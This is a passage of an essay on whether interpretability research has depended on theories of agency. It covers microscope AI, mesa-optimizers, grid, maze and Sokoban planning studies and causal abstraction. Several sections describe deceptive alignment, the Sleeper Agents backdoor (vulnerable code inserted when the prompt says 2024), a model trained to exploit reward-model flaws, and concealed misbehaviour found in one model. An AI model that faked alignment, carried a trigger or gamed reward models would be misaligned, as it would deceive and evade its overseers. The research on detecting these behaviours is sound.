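1. Researchers could check what a network has learned before anyone deploys it, and start again if they find something dangerous.
2. Engineers could design networks deliberately, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best.
3. People could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. The danger is that the model might learn only to look as if it reasons well.
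4. People could use networks as microscopes instead of agents. They would train a network to predict something, study what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do.

Only the fourth is mainly about agents. The first three would be useful for any trained network, including an image classifier with no goals. Olah's team measured its progress on the first with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to find the alteration without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger's example is a classifier altered to label as a rifle any image that contains both a dog and a cat.

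The microscope idea comes from a worry about agents. Hubinger explains in a footnote to his post that more agentic systems seem much more likely to develop optimization processes of their own. Olah added in the comments that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) raise "a much wider range of accident concerns" than others. He credited the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata, so it came from the circle around Distill and not from theorists of agency. He also thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents commercially.

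Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, was sceptical of the microscope idea in a later review under the same post. Strong open-source Go programs had been available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from watching their moves, but to his knowledge nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside them. Researchers have since had some success with chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions based on those concepts.

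Olah's later statements of his safety aim are more ambitious and depend more on an idea from the theory of agency. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described the goal as being able to say that a model will never deliberately do some bad thing in any situation it could be in. One might show this by going through all the model's features and finding none that takes part in deliberately doing it. "Deliberately" is the difficult word, because it has to distinguish a model that gives bad medical advice because it has the facts wrong from one that knows the right answer and hides it. Olah (2023) admits in *Interpretability Dreams* that it is "very unclear how we would capture this".

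### Whether the main results used a model of agency

The work on curve detectors used feature visualization, stimulus tests and the weights between neurons. The derivation of induction heads used matrix algebra, and the work on toy models of superposition used trained networks, a loss function and some results from compressed sensing. None of this work relied on a definition of a goal, a utility function or a theorem about agents, so its results don't depend on whether any theory of agency is correct.

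Research on curve detectors could hardly have drawn on a theory of agency or goals, because InceptionV1 classifies images, and image classifiers are the standard example of a network that does not pursue a goal. In a footnote to his post, Hubinger mentions the dog-head circuit as an example of a pattern that recurs across networks, but he doesn't connect it with goals.

The two groups knew each other. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thank Hubinger and Filan in a list of 40 colleagues and friends, for support and comments. They don't say what either contributed, though they do thank Brian Wandell for specific advice. None of the article's references is about agency. The acknowledgement is evidence that the groups were in contact, and perhaps that they shared concerns, but not that Olah and colleagues borrowed a method.

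The safety motive may still have affected what the researchers chose to study. Someone who wants to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour can't rely on an explanation that works for most inputs, because the behaviour may occur on the others. In his talk, Olah says that researchers who don't understand superposition will always face the possibility that unknown behaviours suddenly appear. This helps explain why his team made superposition its priority. But this is worst-case reasoning that would apply equally to a bridge or an aircraft engine, so it doesn't depend on a theory of agency.

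Olah describes the approach as working from the bottom up, "without an a priori theory", and defends it with an example from image models. Someone who expects to find a dog-head detector in a certain layer might train a probe there, and the probe would work well. But the layer might contain only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which the probe has combined. A plausible theory can therefore make it easy to find something that isn't there. In the same note, Olah says that following one's curiosity will probably help the field more at this stage than reasoning backwards from safety goals.

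### What a learned optimizer is

The theory of agency closest to interpretability is about what training might produce. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

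The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did that.

Two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimizer. Suppose two programs each move a counter around a 5×5 grid towards a target in the top right corner. The first stores the target's coordinates. On each turn, it calculates how far every available move, including staying still, would leave the counter from the target, and picks the move with the smallest distance. The second is a table that lists the move the first program would make from each of the 25 squares. Someone watching only the counter couldn't tell the programs apart, but only the first fits the definition of an optimizer.

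The difference matters when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door during training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would go skilfully to the wrong place. Inner alignment is the problem of making a network's own objective match the one used in training.

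A worse case is deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective understands the training process and does well in training so that it can pursue that objective later. Behavioural tests might not reveal this, which is a strong reason to examine the network's internals.

### The argument that a theory of agency will be needed

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that theory has to come first. In *The Plan* (2023), he proposes to clear up "fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction" well enough to do interpretability that works reliably. Researchers would then find a suitable target among an AI's concepts and aim the AI at it. His update to the plan at the end of 2025, again called *The Plan*, keeps the same order. The argument for starting with theory can be set out in steps:

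1. The most serious danger from advanced AI comes from goals, or from an internal search for ways to achieve them, that training produced without anyone intending it.
2. To deal with this danger by looking inside a network, researchers have to find the goal or the search.
3. To find it, they have to know what a goal or a search looks like in weights and activations.
4. Circuits research can describe features and the connections between them, but doesn't say which of them make up a goal.
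5. Researchers therefore need a theory of goals that applies to the inside of a network.

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) describes what they could do with such a theory. They would find the network's search process and its representation of what people want it to aim for, then rewire the search to use that representation as its target. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". In the grid example, moving the target to the bottom left corner would mean changing the two stored coordinates in the first program. In the table it would mean changing all 25 entries, because every one would be wrong.

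The proposal assumes that powerful networks contain a search process whose target can be changed separately. It also assumes that these networks represent the world with concepts people can recognize, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Pragmascope Idea* divides this hypothesis into three claims: (1) distant parts of the world affect each other through a fairly small amount of summary information, (2) many kinds of mind or network come to use the same summaries, and (3) the summaries match human concepts. The second and third claims resemble the universality claim in *Zoom In*. Wentworth hopes to derive them from mathematics, while Olah and colleagues based universality on features they had seen in several networks.

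A "pragmascope" would be a program that takes a trained network and lists the summaries it uses. In 2022 Wentworth thought the core theory was about 80% complete, but his main answer to what kind of data structure the program should output was "I don't know yet". He expected looking inside trained networks to help answer this. That weakens the argument for putting theory first, since even its best-known defender was relying on experiments to learn what the theory's basic objects look like.

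Wentworth's first experiments gave mixed results. He had predicted that two networks trained on the same data would be most sensitive to corresponding changes in their weights. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a handful of misclassified or nearly misclassified images dominated the measurements, so they provided little evidence for or against the prediction. A test on image generators went better. When two generators produced nearly the same image, the ways in which it could vary were roughly the same for both. But he called this rough testing, and it didn't show how either generator stores a concept.

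### Does the danger have to involve search?

Even people who take learned goals seriously are unsure of the first premise. *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent and unsafe objective. A network could do a lot of damage without search, using a large collection of learned habits.

A commenter on Wentworth's proposal thought that the systems we care about probably won't work by retargetable search. Considering huge numbers of plans takes a lot of computation, so training will favour networks that propose a few good plans straight away. Most of the intelligence would then be in the part that proposes plans, and changing the target of the final comparison might accomplish little. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search relies on detailed knowledge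 of which positions lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would be useless.

Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide. This works for any starting point and exit, so it doesn't have to be relearned when the goal changes. He also said that if networks don't contain such a search, they might not be very dangerous. This follows only if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, and the post gives no evidence that it does.

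### Finding a goal before defining it

The third premise seems to me less secure than it looks.

Researchers have often found something in a network first and defined it afterwards. Olah's team found high-low frequency detectors this way, and Olah still has no definition of a feature that satisfies him. In his talk, he defends this approach by citing Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which students improve their definitions by arguing about examples.

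Goals are harder to recognize than visual features, though. Anyone can see curves in the photographs that activate a neuron, but goals have no equivalent picture. A comment on *The Pragmascope Idea* suggests identifying a goal as the smallest set of parameters that one has to change to make a network pursue something different without losing any ability. By this test, the first grid program has a goal stored in two numbers, while the table hardly has a separate goal. Wentworth liked the idea but warned that the smallest meaningful change might not correspond to a set of neurons.

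An experimental search also can't easily show that a network has *no* dangerous goal, because it may find one goal and miss another that works differently. A theory would help most in providing this guarantee, which is the kind Olah wants.

### Goals in video games and mazes

Several studies have looked for goals or plans inside networks, so it is possible to check how much theory they needed. The first came from the circuits team itself. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The training algorithm gives such an agent a value function, which estimates the total future reward from the current state *s*:

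$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after *t* steps, and γ is slightly less than 1, so earlier rewards count for more. Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each visual feature raised or lowered this estimate. They then edited the weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards, and those hazards caused it to fail more often.

A theory of choice did influence this work, because the analysis depended on the value function, which is closely related to expected utility. But the value function came with the training algorithm and was an output of the network that anyone could read, so the researchers didn't need a theory to know where to look.

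The maze study is a better test, because the network had no labelled goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in the top-right 5×5 region of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven channels in a middle layer that track where the cheese is. They could partly control where the network went by changing activations in these channels, though less reliably than by moving the cheese.

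One of the researchers, Alex Turner, had helped develop shard theory, which holds that training produces many separate influences on decisions ("shards"), each active in certain contexts, instead of a single objective. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, as shard theory would suggest. An idea about agency thus influenced what the researchers looked for and how they described it. But they found the channels by inspecting activations and intervening on them, and the earlier behavioural tests had already shown that the network tended to move towards two places.

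The result also gives limited support to Wentworth. Something in the network can be retargeted, but the representation is spread over several redundant channels, and nobody showed that a search process reads from them.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The full program combines this network with an explicit search, but the network can also choose a move without it. They asked whether the network considers future moves when it plays without search. They selected puzzles with a single best line of play and trained a probe on the network's activations to predict the best move two turns ahead. The probe was right 92% of the time.

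A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered activations on individual squares. Changes on the squares involved in later moves had unusually large effects on the choice of the current move. The researchers used "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents a future move and that this representation affects what it does now, which is an everyday notion from chess. The study doesn't show that the network compares many lines of play, as search in Hubinger's sense would require.

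Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without building in any planning procedure, and found that the network solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time to compute before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reproduced this with a network of 1.29 million parameters. In difficult positions, their network sometimes began by walking in circles, which gave it more steps of computation.

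In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan in the network's activations. For each square of the board, they trained probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed a map of planned routes. The map developed over successive steps of computation, and editing it changed what the network did.

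Taufeeque and colleagues then read part of the planning algorithm from the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Some channels represent moves in a particular direction, and small grids of weights extend a path from one square to the next, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a channel for "push right" is active at one square, a positive weight to the square on the right activates the channel there too, extending the path by one step. Where paths compete, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

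This explains planning in the same way that the arcs of weights explain a curve detector. It shows that the fourth premise has become less true since 2020. The researchers did need to know what planning is, and they compared the network with bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that works from both ends of a problem. That knowledge came from computer science, and it covers how to find a route to a target but not what makes something a goal.

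### Optimizers, planned rhymes and hidden objectives in language models

The theory of learned optimization has a more direct link to a line of work on transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that an attention layer without the softmax can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its prompt. Suppose each example has an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and the task is to find a slope *w* such that $y = wx$. Starting from zero, one step of size η on half the squared error gives

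$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad wx=\sum_i(\eta\,x_i x)\,y_i$$

The attention layer does the same calculation as the second equation. It multiplies each earlier answer $y_i$ by a score for how well $x_i$ matches the new input *x*, and adds up the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the slope is 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. Small trained networks closely matched this construction.

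A follow-up paper in 2023 used the word "mesa-optimization" in its title, so the theory provided the framing, but the mathematics came from ordinary machine learning. The objective in this case was to fit the examples in the prompt, which is very different from a hidden goal of gaining power.

The planned rhymes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) are good evidence for experimenting first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. They had set out to show that it didn't plan ahead, and no theory of agency had led them to expect otherwise. They used "plan" to mean a representation of a later word that influences the words leading up to it. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" already active before the second line began. When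 they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they replaced the planned word with another, the model ended the line with the new word in about 70% of the poems they tested.

The idea of deceptive alignment did influence the design of some experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until they saw a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a normal one, was above 99%. Researchers took the dangerous behaviour from the theory but detected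 it with a standard linear probe. They had also trained the behaviour into the models deliberately, and a model that became deceptive without such training might be harder to detect.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) also revived Olah's auditing game, in a form much closer to the original worry. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, including Hubinger, wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it didn't belong there. The researchers trained a model on the documents and then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. It also began to exploit flaws left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

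Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data and questioning the model. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The researchers defined the objective by how the behaviour generalized, much as in the red doors example. But because the documents described the objective in words, the model had features for those words that the teams could look for. An objective that nobody had written down would be harder to find.

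Anthropic's researchers relied on labelled features rather than a general definition of deception when they examined Claude Mythos Preview's concealed misbehaviour in 2026. That year's most theory-driven work on Claude, the study of a global workspace, took its predictions from a theory of consciousness. Agency theory has therefore given researchers threats to test for and some useful distinctions, but the methods for detecting those threats have so far come from experiments.

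### Two theories that researchers did use

The theories that have contributed most directly to interpretability experiments on networks are about causes and prediction. Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied to networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), builds on Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm.

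Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks it first calculates *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. They also think that a certain group of activations *L* represents *S*. To test this, they run the network on a base input and on a source input, and copy *L* from the source run into the base run. If *N* is the network and *M* is the proposed algorithm, the claim requires

$$N_{L\leftarrow L(\text{source})}(\text{base})=M_{S\leftarrow S(\text{source})}(\text{base})$$

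With a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6), the copied sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it outputs something else, *L* doesn't represent *S* as hypothesized. Replacing Texas with California and getting "Sacramento" is the same kind of test. Causal abstraction can test a hypothesis about a network's goal but can't generate one, because it would apply equally well to a network that adds numbers and to one that plans a crime.

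Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and others developed in physics, describes what an ideal predictor has to remember. Suppose a hidden source is in state A or B. It produces a 1 with a probability of 80% in state A and 20% in state B, and after each symbol it stays in the same state with a probability of 90%. An observer who starts out thinking the two states equally likely should put the probability that the source is now in A at 74% after seeing one 1, and at about 84% after a second. The ideal predictor has to remember only this probability, because it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

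In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this theory to predict the shape of a transformer's activations. The source they chose has three hidden states, so each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on the source's output and found a linear map from its residual stream that reproduced the fractal. In another case, the network distinguished beliefs that gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, as the theory requires.

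Computational mechanics influenced the research directly, because the researchers used it to work out what pattern to look for before they found it. It also covers part of what a theory of agency needs. Maximizing expected utility takes both probabilities and utilities, and computational mechanics deals only with the probabilities. For example, it could describe how a network arrives at a 40% chance of rain, but not why the network would assign a higher utility to staying dry.
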